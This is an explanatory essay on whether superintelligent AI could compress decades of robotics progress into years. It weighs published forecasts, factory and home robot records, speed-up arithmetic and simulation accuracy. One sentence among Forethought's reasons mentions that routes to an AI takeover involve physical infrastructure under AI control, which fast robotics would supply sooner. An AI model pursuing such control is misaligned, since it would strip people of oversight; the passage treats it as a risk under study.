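# Could artificial superintelligence compress decades of robotics progress into years?

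## What is claimed, and how far has robotics come?

Robotics, the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and physically act on them, has advanced unevenly. Robot arms have welded car bodies for decades, but in late 2026 a robot that could reliably tidy an unfamiliar living room unaided was still a research goal. Several forecasts of advanced AI predict that progress would speed up soon after the arrival of artificial superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Such a system could design robots, write their software and plan the factories that make them, so decades' worth of progress might arrive in a few years. Critics mostly accept that an AI could be this capable but dispute the timetable, because robots must still be built, broken, repaired and mass-produced, and faster thinking does not shorten all of those steps equally.

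### Three claims under one name

The best-known recent statement of this claim is *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a part of Situational Awareness that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It opens with a 1965 passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at all such activities could design still better machines. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to improve AI first and then move into other fields, where they would compress a century of human research effort into years and "solve robotics" along the way. He is optimistic about robots because he thinks they are mainly a problem of learning algorithms and that the hardware problem is already well on its way to being solved. He expects a delay of a few years at most to work out the algorithms, run physical tests,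 which are slower than simulated ones, and produce the first robots before robots can build the factories.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a wider claim that covers all technology. They think it more likely than not that AI would deliver, within ten years, all the advances people would expect by 2125 if progress continued at the pace of the last century. The ten years would begin soon after AI matches human researchers, possibly with a lag of a few years.

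That headline figure is an average over all technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it can reach a century's worth of progress even if some fields barely move, and robotics could be one of those fields. They have separate reasons for thinking it would not be. They list robotics among the fields where good simulations could often replace physical experiments, and they name control and cost as its two main barriers. They expect better AI to overcome the control problem, and they expect cost to fall along a learning curve, the regular drop in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles.

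Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar present as a rough research note, covers growth in the number of robots. It describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. In their account, AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers, and much later very small machines take over production. They expect this to begin after the intelligence explosion (the rapid rise in AI ability once AI does AI research) and to run more slowly at first. They measure speed by doubling time, which is how long the number of robots, or the output of an economy, takes to double.

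"Rapid robotics progress" can mean at least three things: faster invention of better robots, with new bodies, materials, motors and sensors; faster improvement of the software that runs them; or faster growth in the number of robots at work. Each can easily happen without the others. A software update can reach all the robots in a fleet overnight without strengthening their grip. A superb new motor has little practical effect until a factory makes it in large numbers, and a factory can produce mediocre robots at an ever faster rate. Aschenbrenner's case rests almost wholly on software, and Davidson and Hadshar's mostly on the number of robots. An argument that better control software will lead to robots filling the world's factories therefore also needs evidence that enough robots can be built and put to work.

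Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes the related complaint that the well-known accounts of an intelligence explosion predict fast progress in robotics without specifying which problems need to be solved.

Forethought's note gives four reasons why the speed matters. In a fast transition, the country that led in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Many routes to an AI takeover involve new physical infrastructure under AI control, and fast robotics would bring that infrastructure sooner. More robots could also build more power stations and chip factories, which would support further AI development. Finally, some technologies may stall until there is enough physical equipment to run their experiments.

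### How engineers develop a robot

A robot's body consists of a frame, joints, and a hand or tool. Actuators, such as motors with gearboxes or artificial muscles, move the body. Sensors measure the robot's surroundings and the robot itself. The most common are cameras and devices that measure the angle of each joint, and some robots also have touch sensors in their fingers.

A robot's control policy is the software that turns what its sensors detect into commands for its motors. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian humanoid maker Figure, describes a recent example. The policy takes in images from cameras in the head and palms, pressure readings from the fingertips and the position of the whole body, and it outputs commands for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers. Many newer policies are vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images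 and a verbal instruction and output robot movements.

Engineers teach such a network in two main ways. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by controlling a robot remotely (teleoperation), and the network learns to reproduce what they did. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries things, and the training procedure strengthens whatever worked. Trial and error on a real robot is slow and wears its parts, so much of it happens in a simulator, a program that predicts how a robot and its surroundings will move. Figure trained its balance software entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. The engineers randomly varied the conditions so that the software would also work on a real robot. Conventional simulators compute motion from equations of physics, but a simulator can also be a world model, which is a neural network, usually trained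 on video, that predicts what will happen next.

Simulators are inexact, so a robot performs differently in simulation than it does when built and run. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap, and it is one reason engineers still need physical tests. They design, build, test and revise prototypes in rounds called iteration cycles. A cycle that changes only software can finish in hours if a simulator is accurate enough to test the result, but a cycle that changes a gearbox has to wait for the new gearbox to be made. Most teams settle the robot's body first and then develop software for it. Co-design is an attempt to improve on this by optimising the body and its control software together.

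Production comes last and brings new problems, because a design that works once in a laboratory has to work thousands of times with parts from ordinary suppliers.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Factory arms are the most mature part of robotics. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, put the stock of industrial robots at five million in 2025, more than double that of seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 354,000 of them in China. These machines are better than humanoids at repetitive work. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) reports that a dedicated welding installation is cheaper and more reliable than several humanoid welders. Some arms now do finer work as well. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes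 a system that a Shanghai factory already uses to plug memory cards into servers.

Four-legged robots are used more narrowly, mostly for inspection. Vedomosti writes that Hyundai has used Boston Dynamics' robot dogs in its plants since 2021 to check equipment and report oil spills and dropped parts. At the company's Singapore plant, the robots also followed workers and recorded the results, which software compared with a reference.

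Humanoids draw most of the attention but make up a tiny share of all robots. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that about 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, and that many did no productive work and went to research institutions or to companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers' pilots used single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids per plant. But sales are rising steeply. The market research firm International Data counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, up 432% from a year earlier, according to City News Service. The two counts differ in scope because the 7,000 excludes consumer and military models.

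The most detailed factory record comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. A Figure 02 robot there placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in roughly 1,250 hours of operation, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. That is a little over one part a minute. BMW also had to add safety barriers and improve the plant's wireless coverage. The next model, Figure 03, arrived in June 2026 with the harder task of picking unsorted components out of large containers and laying them on trolleys in the right order.

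City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that Kuavo humanoids at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings need 35 to 40 seconds to load one part, while a skilled worker takes about 15 and a fixed arm can manage 10. The humanoids succeed more than 98% of the time, after some 15,000 rounds of grasp training. A 98% success rate at that pace would mean one fumble per robot about every half hour. Their advantage is flexibility, since small firms often switch products and a fixed arm does not adapt easily. The report also forecasts that humanoids will be unable to do wiring, welding, painting and polishing in car production for at least another eight years, though it does not assume anything like a superintelligence.

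Announcements from the autumn of 2026 show that the industry is moving from trials towards production but has not reached it. Volvo said on 26 November that it was training a wheeled humanoid in Ghent to put parts into two fixtures and that a wider pilot would follow in 2027, according to eWeek's *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot*. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO agreed to take up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed. Tesla has begun producing its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, and *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that shipments to customers could start in 2027. Tesla is keeping this year's units for internal tests and data collection, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, named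 reliability as a central obstacle, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*.

Homes are harder than factories because nobody has arranged them for a robot. In September 2026 Figure published results from 30 homes that its robots had not trained in, with tasks such as tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, Market Business News reports, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. The improvement came from data alone, on unchanged hardware, which supports the view that software holds present robots back, at least for chores like these. A 44% failure rate is still far too high for daily use.

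Companies that already sell household robot help rely on human operators. According to ekriti's *Ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ καθαρίζουν σπίτια με 26 ευρώ την ώρα*, Tau Robotics sends humanoids to clean flats in San Francisco for $30 a session of up to an hour. A trained operator steers each one remotely, and the company admits that they are slower and less capable than a human cleaner. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home robot that does basic chores alone and relies on a remote employee for the rest. In an early press test described in SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, with a person steering it throughout. Poor machine intelligence cannot explain that slowness, so some of the fault must lie with the robot's body or with the link between operator and machine. This counts against the view that robots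 lack only better algorithms.

### Why AI moved faster in software and mathematics

The usual explanation for robotics' slower progress is a lack of data. Language models learned from the text of the internet, and no comparable record exists of robots handling objects, as Fortune (2026) notes. Aschenbrenner says the same in Situational Awareness, and expects simulation, synthetic data and clever training methods to make up for the shortage. Robot companies hope to fill the gap by putting robots to work early, so that the data each one gathers improves the rest.

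The difficulty of practice matters at least as much. An AI system can attempt a mathematics problem many thousands of times, and a program can check the answers at once. A robot's attempt takes real time on a real machine. Inference Magazine points out that failure can also do more harm in robotics, since a self-driving car's misperception can kill someone, while a language model's invented fact is a nuisance. Robotics research also depends on physical trials. Developers can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but somebody eventually has to run an automated robotics researcher's new method on robots to learn whether it is better.

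Physical settings also vary in ways that are hard to list in advance. *π0.5* (2025), from the robot software company Physical Intelligence, identified generalisation as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility. Generalisation here means the ability to do even a simple task in a new place or with new objects. Engineers at the bearing factory faced a similar problem. City News Service reports that success rates above 95% were feasible in the laboratory, but oil stains, passing workers and changing light forced the engineers to keep refining their data on the production line.

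Forethought estimates in its note that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, compared with a doubling time of perhaps one to four years for robot technology. The robot estimate is a loose guess, and at its fast end robot technology would improve twice as fast as chips. AI and robots differ much more clearly in how quickly they can be copied. A laboratory can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it is trained, while a company that had perfected a humanoid would still need years to build its first few million.

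## Why would faster thinking speed up robotics, and by how much?

The case for a large speed-up starts with how much research AI systems could do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. By comparison, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are about ten million human researchers worldwide.

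Such a workforce could write control software and work through mechanical designs far faster than any human team, and it could move many tests into simulators. When a physical test was still needed, it could choose a more useful one. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour to designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. A team that learned more from each prototype should need fewer rounds of prototyping. Money would also move towards whatever was scarce, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more investment in equipment and more experiments run in parallel, at first by people and later by robots.

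How much time all this saves depends on how the work divides between thinking and handling things.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose a process has several parts that follow one another, and each part speeds up by a different amount. The new total is the sum of each part's old time divided by its own speed-up:

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

Computer engineers use a version of this rule, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program will run when only part of it can run on extra processors.

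As an example with invented numbers, a robotics programme might take human researchers 20 years, with 8 spent on thinking and coding, 6 on tests that simulation can replace, and 6 on physical building and testing. That total is at the top of the ten to twenty years that the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, allows for a new research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. If AI makes the thinking, coding and replaceable tests 100 times faster, the programme takes 0.08 + 0.06 + 6 = 6.14 years. It is only about three times faster overall because the physical work still takes 6 years.

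Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than seven weeks. Tripling the speed of the physical work would save four years, bringing the total to 2.14 years. That is roughly nine times faster than the human programme, close to the tenfold acceleration MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast for technology as a whole.

The answer is very sensitive to the physical share:

| Physical work that simulation cannot replace | Total if everything else is 100 times faster | Total if physical work is also 3 times faster |
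|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 years | 2.18 years | 0.85 years |
| 6 of 20 years | 6.14 years | 2.14 years |
| 12 of 20 years | 12.08 years | 4.08 years |

The bottom row shows the original programme if simulators are too inaccurate to replace any of the tests. Two forecasters who agree about how clever the AI will be could still give timetables that differ more than fivefold.

The rule is a simplification, because design and testing overlap in a real programme. It also treats physical time as a single quantity, although it depends on both the number of rounds and the length of each. If the six physical years were 24 rounds of three months, cutting them to 12 rounds of two months would give a threefold speed-up, even though each round would be only a third shorter.

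### Why a hundred times more researchers are not a hundred times faster

The example took the hundredfold speed-up of thinking for granted. A single AI that thinks 100 times faster might deliver it, but 100 times as many researchers would not, because they get in each other's way and duplicate each other's work. Economists describe this with a research production function. The version that MacAskill and Moorhouse use is

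g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is the amount of research effort, A is the level that technology has already reached, and α is a constant.

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, so 100 times the effort in a year gives only about 30 times the pace, and ten times the pace takes about 21.5 times the effort. The exponent β measures how much harder discoveries become once people have made the easy ones. At their value of 2.4, doubling the level of technology cuts the pace from the same effort to about a fifth. Keeping progress at ten times its usual pace for a decade therefore requires raising effort 21.5-fold at the start and then by 40% every year, to about 620 times the original level by the end.

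MacAskill and Moorhouse are not worried by these numbers because even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They also think λ may be higher for AI. Part of the historical loss seems to come from each wave of new researchers being less able on average than the last, which would not happen with copies of an AI. But their parameters describe the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, and nobody has shown that the same values apply to robotics.

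To account for laboratories and physical labour, the model splits research effort S into a cognitive part C and a physical part P, with S = C^0.7 × P^0.3. The 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If the physical part stays fixed, making progress ten times faster takes about 80 times as much thinking, compared with 21.5 times without the split.

That penalty is mild because the chosen formula lets enough thinking make up for any shortage of equipment. A ten-million-fold increase in thinking, with no extra laboratories, would at first raise the pace more than 4,000-fold. In the 20-year example, by contrast, no amount of thinking shortens the six years of physical work, so the speed-up can't exceed 3.3-fold. Much of the disagreement about robotics is over which assumption is closer to the truth, that thinking can replace physical work or that each needs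 the other.

Economists have studied the same question for economic growth in general. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several models in which thought and other inputs cannot easily replace each other, so the steps that are hardest to improve, or "weak links", limit growth. It also describes a newer model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

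In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a more pessimistic formula, in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. The reasoning is that researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. Under this formula, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress only about 13 times faster. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade then no longer seems clear, especially once they allow for discoveries getting harder. Because robotics requires building and breaking machines, I would be wary of any formula that predicts much faster progress than this one.

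*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, models AI research as a set of tasks that cannot substitute for one another at all, the opposite extreme from free substitution. How fast AI does its own tasks then makes no difference, because people are the bottleneck on the rest. The speedup depends on the fraction f of tasks that AI can do, because people can move to the remaining tasks and give each one 1/(1 − f) times as much labour, or ten times as much at 90% automation. A robotics laboratory could gain in the same way if it were short of technicians, but not if it were waiting for a part.

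### Even AI research has to wait for experiments

Even in AI research, which needs no workshop, forecasters who expect dramatic acceleration still expect progress to increase far less than labour. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional leading AI company. By September 2027 in the story, the company runs 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at AI research than any human, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person. This is nominally equivalent to the labour of 15 million researchers, but it speeds up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because the company has limited computing power for experiments.

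The gap is just as striking six months earlier in the scenario, when the company has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, yet progress is only four times faster. These figures are guesses, but the forecasters have no wish to play down what AI could do.

The scenario measures speed-ups by a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary research progress the company makes in one week, including time spent waiting for experiments. A high multiplier lets researchers reach a technology's limits sooner but does not change those limits. If human researchers would reach diminishing returns and physical limits after 5 to 10 years, researchers with a multiplier of 100 would reach them after 18 to 37 days.

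In a later model from the same group, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), extra coding ability matters less as computing power for experiments runs short. Further gains then come mainly from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. That skill should matter even more in robotics, where a badly chosen experiment can waste a prototype as well as computer time.

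Better algorithms can also ease hardware limits in AI research, whereas a better algorithm for controlling a robot doesn't shorten the wait for a gearbox. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that better algorithms have made AI experiments more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

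In his essay, Amodei expects enormous progress but explains why it would not be instant. He lists five things that would still limit progress once intelligence is plentiful: the outside world moves at its own speed, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, laws and human habits slow things down, and some physical limits are absolute. He includes hardware under the first limit, and also notes there that many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last.

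Applying this to biology, he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because too many things would have to work the first time, including the design of expensive equipment. He argues that experiments and hardware design take a certain amount of time and must be repeated a certain number of times to learn what can't be deduced, though many projects could run in parallel.

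Amodei makes no such estimate for robotics, and his estimate for biology does not carry over directly. It rests partly on his view that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology and that many of them are independent of one another. The parts of a robot are less independent. A heavier hand, for example, changes the load on the arm, and then the control software has to change too. Waits in robotics are shorter than in medicine, because a failed grasp takes seconds to observe and a new gripper needs no clinical trial, but probably more of them have to happen in sequence.

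Inference Magazine warns against assuming that robot software will improve as fast as AI does, because new methods have to be tried on real robots. It expects very good AI to "minimise, but not totally eliminate, iteration cycles", after which the speed of making prototypes would limit progress. It argues that robotics could move very quickly only if every task in hardware research became an "intelligence problem".

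Robotics would have to become purely a problem of intelligence only if decades of progress had to fit into weeks rather than years. In the 20-year example, nearly a third of the work stayed physical, and the programme still finished in about two years, assuming the physical work went three times faster.

Computer chips also show that a field can depend on physical experiments and still improve very fast. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to automate chip research later than software research, partly because chip experiments are physical. Yet they report that each doubling of research inputs has historically brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. They warn that the return on thinking alone would be lower. Chips are also a favourable case, so this is weak evidence about robots.

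### Where a robotics laboratory loses its time

SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, by two founders of the start-up Safe Robotics, assesses how fast each activity in robotics is. They class model training as fast, though it needs data and computing power. Mechanical design is mostly slow but starting to speed up, as coding tools become able to describe parts in code. Collecting data by teleoperation is slow because it happens in real time. Reinforcement learning on real robots is slow for the same reason, and they expect it to become the main constraint as models improve.

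They think people most underrate the work of keeping robots running. A research robot has hundreds of moving parts, and one failure can stop the whole machine. As a rough illustration, if a robot had 200 essential parts and each independently worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work together only 82% of the time. When a motor fails, its replacement can take two weeks to arrive.

They say it takes days or weeks to get from a new version of a model to a result on real robots, because somebody has to run the robot and reset the scene after every attempt. They want to cut this to hours with a shared fleet that researchers can use remotely. They are selling that service, so they have a reason to present the delay as serious and fixable. Still, if they are even roughly right, much of the "physical" time in robotics is spent on queuing, repairs and resetting scenes, and better organisation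 could remove some of it without any new science.

### How far the physical part can shrink

Amodei expects other constraints to limit intelligence heavily at first, then loosen as AI finds ways around them, for example by inventing a new kind of experiment or building a better instrument. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI researchers could get more out of existing data. In both views, research can reduce the physical share, which the simple formula holds fixed.

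Running tests in parallel helps too. Suppose engineers want to find the thinnest gear tooth that survives a given load, and they need to narrow the range of possible thicknesses a thousandfold. If they test one gear at a time, each result halves the range, so they need ten rounds and 10 gears. If they test nine at once, each round cuts the range to a tenth, so they need three rounds and 27 gears. Testing 31 at once takes two rounds and 62 gears, and testing 999 at once takes one round. Spending more on gears therefore saves time, but eliminating the last round saved takes 937 extra gears, compared with 17 for the first seven.

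This works because the engineers know in advance what to vary. When a robot hand fails for a reason nobody foresaw, they learn what to test next only from the failure, and extra test rigs would have helped only if one of them had happened to fail the same way sooner. Extra rigs also can't shorten a month-long endurance test, and somebody has to build them first. A threefold speed-up of physical work looks attainable from fewer rounds, quicker repairs and more parallel tests, but a hundredfold one would require eliminating most of the physical work.

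### A slower starting point

All these speed-ups multiply a rate of progress that is probably lower for robots than for AI. Forethought's study of AI research cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. For image recognition, it halved around every 16 months.

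Forethought's looser estimate for robot technology, a doubling every one to four years, rests on little evidence. It draws on Goldman Sachs, which first forecast that robot costs would fall by 15 to 20% a year, equivalent to efficiency doubling every three to four years, and later estimated that they had recently fallen by 40% a year, equivalent to a doubling every 1.4 years. Cost is also a poor measure of what a robot can do, since a robot can halve in price without getting better at any task.

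Over a decade, doubling every year gives a thousandfold improvement, while doubling every four years gives less than sixfold. A tenfold speed-up would cut a one-year doubling time to about five weeks and a four-year doubling time to about five months.

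## How much physical testing can simulation replace?

In the 20-year example, the programme took about six years if simulators replaced half the testing and twelve if they replaced none. Which figure is more realistic depends on how simulators work and where their predictions go wrong.

### What a physics simulator computes

A physics simulator starts from a description of the robot and its surroundings: the shape and mass of each part, the joints that connect the parts, and the motors that drive the joints. It then moves the scene forward in small time steps, usually a few thousandths of a second long. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter from the manual of a widely used simulator, gives the equation that the program solves at every step:

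M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

Here a is the acceleration of every joint, and M describes how strongly the robot's mass resists that acceleration in its current pose. The term c covers gravity and the forces that arise because the parts are already moving. On the other side, τ is the force from motors and springs, f is the force at each point where bodies touch, and Jᵀ converts those contact forces into their effects on the joints.

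The program first uses the joint angles to calculate where every part is, and checks which parts touch. It then turns each motor command into a force. A motor holding a position, for example, pushes harder the further the joint is from that position. Next, the program calculates the contact forces, which must stop bodies from passing through one another. They include friction, which resists sliding up to a limit that rises with the force pressing the surfaces together. The program uses all these forces to calculate the accelerations, updates every speed and position, and starts the next step.

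Contact forces are the hard part to simulate. A finger can push a cup but can't pull it, and the finger may stick, slide or lift off, so the equations change form whenever a contact begins or ends. When several fingers hold the same cup, each force also depends on the others. Finding the exact forces between perfectly hard bodies can take impractically long in the worst case, so simulators approximate them. MuJoCo treats surfaces as slightly soft, which lets bodies overlap a little and then pushes them apart. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, Abuelsamen points out that the depth of the overlap follows from a stiffness that somebody chose.

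### Thousands of robots on one graphics card

Graphics processors are built to do the same arithmetic on many sets of numbers at once, which suits them to running many simulations at once. *mjlab* (2026), which describes a program for training robots, explains that a single data structure holds the state of thousands of independent copies of a scene, so the processor can advance them all together. *Isaac Lab* (2025) adds that running the learning software on the same processor avoids slow data transfers to and from the rest of the computer.

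*LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) timed mjlab simulating a humanoid robot on one consumer graphics card. A single copy of the robot ran at 212 steps per second, and 8,192 copies together ran at 393,183. Each step covers 20 milliseconds of the robot's time, so at the higher rate the card simulates about 2.2 hours of robot experience per second, or more than 21 years per day. The timing excludes the learning itself, so actual training is slower.

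Each of those 8,192 copies ran at roughly the speed of a real robot, so the gain came entirely from running many at once. That is ideal for trial and error with many short attempts but does little to shorten one long test. The fastest single copy, on an ordinary processor, ran about 22 times faster than real time. At that speed, a month-long endurance test would take more than a day to simulate, even if the simulator modelled wear perfectly.

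Simulation speed also depends heavily on how many objects are touching. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators on a cheaper card. The fastest, Genesis, reached 11.1 million steps per second with a robot arm moving at random, but only about 22,000 with a stack of 27 falling cubes. Another simulator, Isaac Lab, ran only about four times slower with the cubes than with the arm.

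### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

Companies already sell walking robots that learned in simulation. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) attributes the widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots to this method, and the slower progress with robot hands to limited touch sensors and poor models of motors. Al-Hafez and colleagues trained a control policy in simulation, then used it to move a real humanoid through a 43-second whole-body motion.

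A walking robot makes a few brief contacts with ground that is far heavier than itself. In a test Abuelsamen describes, the choice of contact model hardly affected how fast a simulated four-legged robot moved on flat ground, but it did make a difference on rough, slippery terrain. A grasping hand, by contrast, makes many lasting contacts, all close to slipping, with an object much lighter than itself. In an earlier comparison that Abuelsamen cites, researchers used four simulators to model a hand gripping a capsule and found the longest time step at which the capsule stayed in the hand. That time step varied by a factor of 500 across the simulators.

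Zhang and colleagues compared seven simulators with a real collision. They rolled a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, repeated this 16 times, and recorded where the cubes were after five seconds. They gave each simulator laboratory measurements of size, mass, friction and bounce. In six simulators, the cubes ended up an average of 2.5 to 5.4 cm from their real positions, even after the researchers paired simulated and real cubes in the most favourable way. Each cube was only 2 cm wide. In the seventh, friction failed to slow the cubes properly and the average error was more than two metres.

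Some of that error would remain in any simulator. According to the MuJoCo manual, even the smallest numerical difference becomes significant once bodies collide, and the same is true of real physics. A simulator can at best predict how often the cubes will land in each place.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists many other causes of the gap between simulation and reality. Most simulators treat a robot's parts as rigid, although real frames bend and gears have some play. Real motors respond late and weaken as the battery drains. Sensor noise varies with temperature, lighting and the surface in view, while many simulators add the same simple random noise everywhere. Soft objects such as cloth change shape as the robot handles them.

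Simulators also tend to leave out wear, which can set in quickly. Abuelsamen cites a durability trial of a robot hand in which the silicone skin on two fingertips degraded after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and sensor wires began to snap after about 4,500. At the pace of the Figure 02 robot in BMW's plant, a hand would make 4,000 grasps in about 56 hours.

Researchers may overstate how much contact contributes to the gap, however. Abuelsamen found that most papers name a cause for the gap without measuring it, and that when researchers did establish one, it was usually the vision system or the motors. *Dex-X* (2026) fits this pattern. Its hand policy produced similar fingertip forces in simulation and on a real robot, but the wrist was off by 2.83 cm on average, which the paper attributes to flex in the arm, object placement and camera calibration. An error of that size matters much more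 for picking up a small object than for placing a foot on level ground.

### Four ways to narrow the gap

The easiest remedy is the random variation that Figure used for its balance software, in which each copy of the scene has slightly different friction, masses and delays. The choice of ranges matters a great deal. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compared success rates in simulation and reality on six hand tasks, and reports an average gap of 28.5 percentage points with plain randomisation, 19.2 when an automatic procedure adjusted the ranges, and 8.3 when a large pretrained AI model guided them. Random variation makes control software more tolerant of errors, but a designer can't use it to predict whether a particular gear tooth will break.

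A second approach is to measure the real robot and tune the simulator to match. In *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026), a humanoid made movements chosen to reveal 60 unknown quantities, such as the friction in each joint and the lag in its motors. Tuning reduced the simulator's prediction error on new movements by 14.4%, so most of the error remained. Tuning can still determine whether a policy works at all. Abuelsamen cites a study in which the best-tuned model led to 8 successful grasps out of 10 and the worst to none. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that transfer failed without accurate models of the robot's motors, and that tuning the simulator brought the typical joint error below two degrees. But *TDC* (2026) points out that measurement can't make up for a contact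 model that is too simple to describe real contact.

Researchers can also rebuild real scenes as simulations. *Agentic Real2Sim* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this from recordings of a robot handling objects. AI agents pick out the objects, reconstruct their shapes, estimate their materials and masses, and place them in the MuJoCo simulator, where a simulated robot repeats the recorded movements. The replay succeeded for 242 of 500 recordings (48.4%). However, the system shifts the object slightly until the simulated grasp succeeds, so a successful replay is only weak evidence that the physics is right. Chen and colleagues did not check the physical parameters directly.

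The better evidence comes from a policy trained only on real demonstrations. Across six pick-and-place tasks, its success rates in the rebuilt scenes and on the real robot had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The simulated success rates could be used to separate easy tasks from hard ones, though they did not always match the real ones. Rebuilding is also fairly quick. *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports a median of 46 minutes per recording.

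World models, simulators that learn from video, can generate training data for robots. *DreamGen* (2025) trained a world model on 2,884 recordings of a humanoid picking up and moving objects, then used it to generate 50 examples of each of 14 new behaviours. Training a policy only on the generated examples raised its success rate on those behaviours from 11.2% to 43.2%.

Newer systems also use world models to test policies. *WoVR+* (2026) compared 120 generated attempts with 120 real ones for each of six combinations of task and policy, and the success rates had a correlation of 0.97. Additional training on generated attempts raised real success from 71% to 91% when objects started in the same places, but only from about 73% to 77% when their positions varied. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as a physics simulator, with an average difference of 2.8 percentage points,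 but agreement between two simulators doesn't show that either matches a real robot.

World models can show a failed grasp as a success. *DreamTrue* (2026) observed this in existing models and reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, again measured against a physics simulator. In *Robotics has a scaling law*, Li argues that these models are weakest at contact and deformation because video does not record force. World models are probably also less useful for designing new robot bodies than for training existing ones, because there is no video of robots that haven't been built.

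### Why a search through millions of designs magnifies errors

A simulator that is good enough to test one design can still mislead engineers who use it to search through a million. Suppose that 1% of the designs work, and that the simulator passes 95% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones. It would then pass 9,500 of the 10,000 good designs and 19,800 of the 990,000 bad ones. Only about 32% of the designs that pass would work, because there are so many more bad designs than good ones. Halving the false-pass rate to 1% would raise that share to about 49%.

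| Designs that truly work | Bad designs that pass | Passing designs that work | Average builds per working design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 32% | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 49% | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 212 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.9% | 106 |

Even in the third row, the simulator removes about 98% of the physical tests, since engineers who picked designs at random would need about 10,000 builds to find one that worked. That still leaves 212 builds, which is a lot. A smaller share of more ambitious designs will work, so the simulator needs a much lower false-pass rate to screen them.

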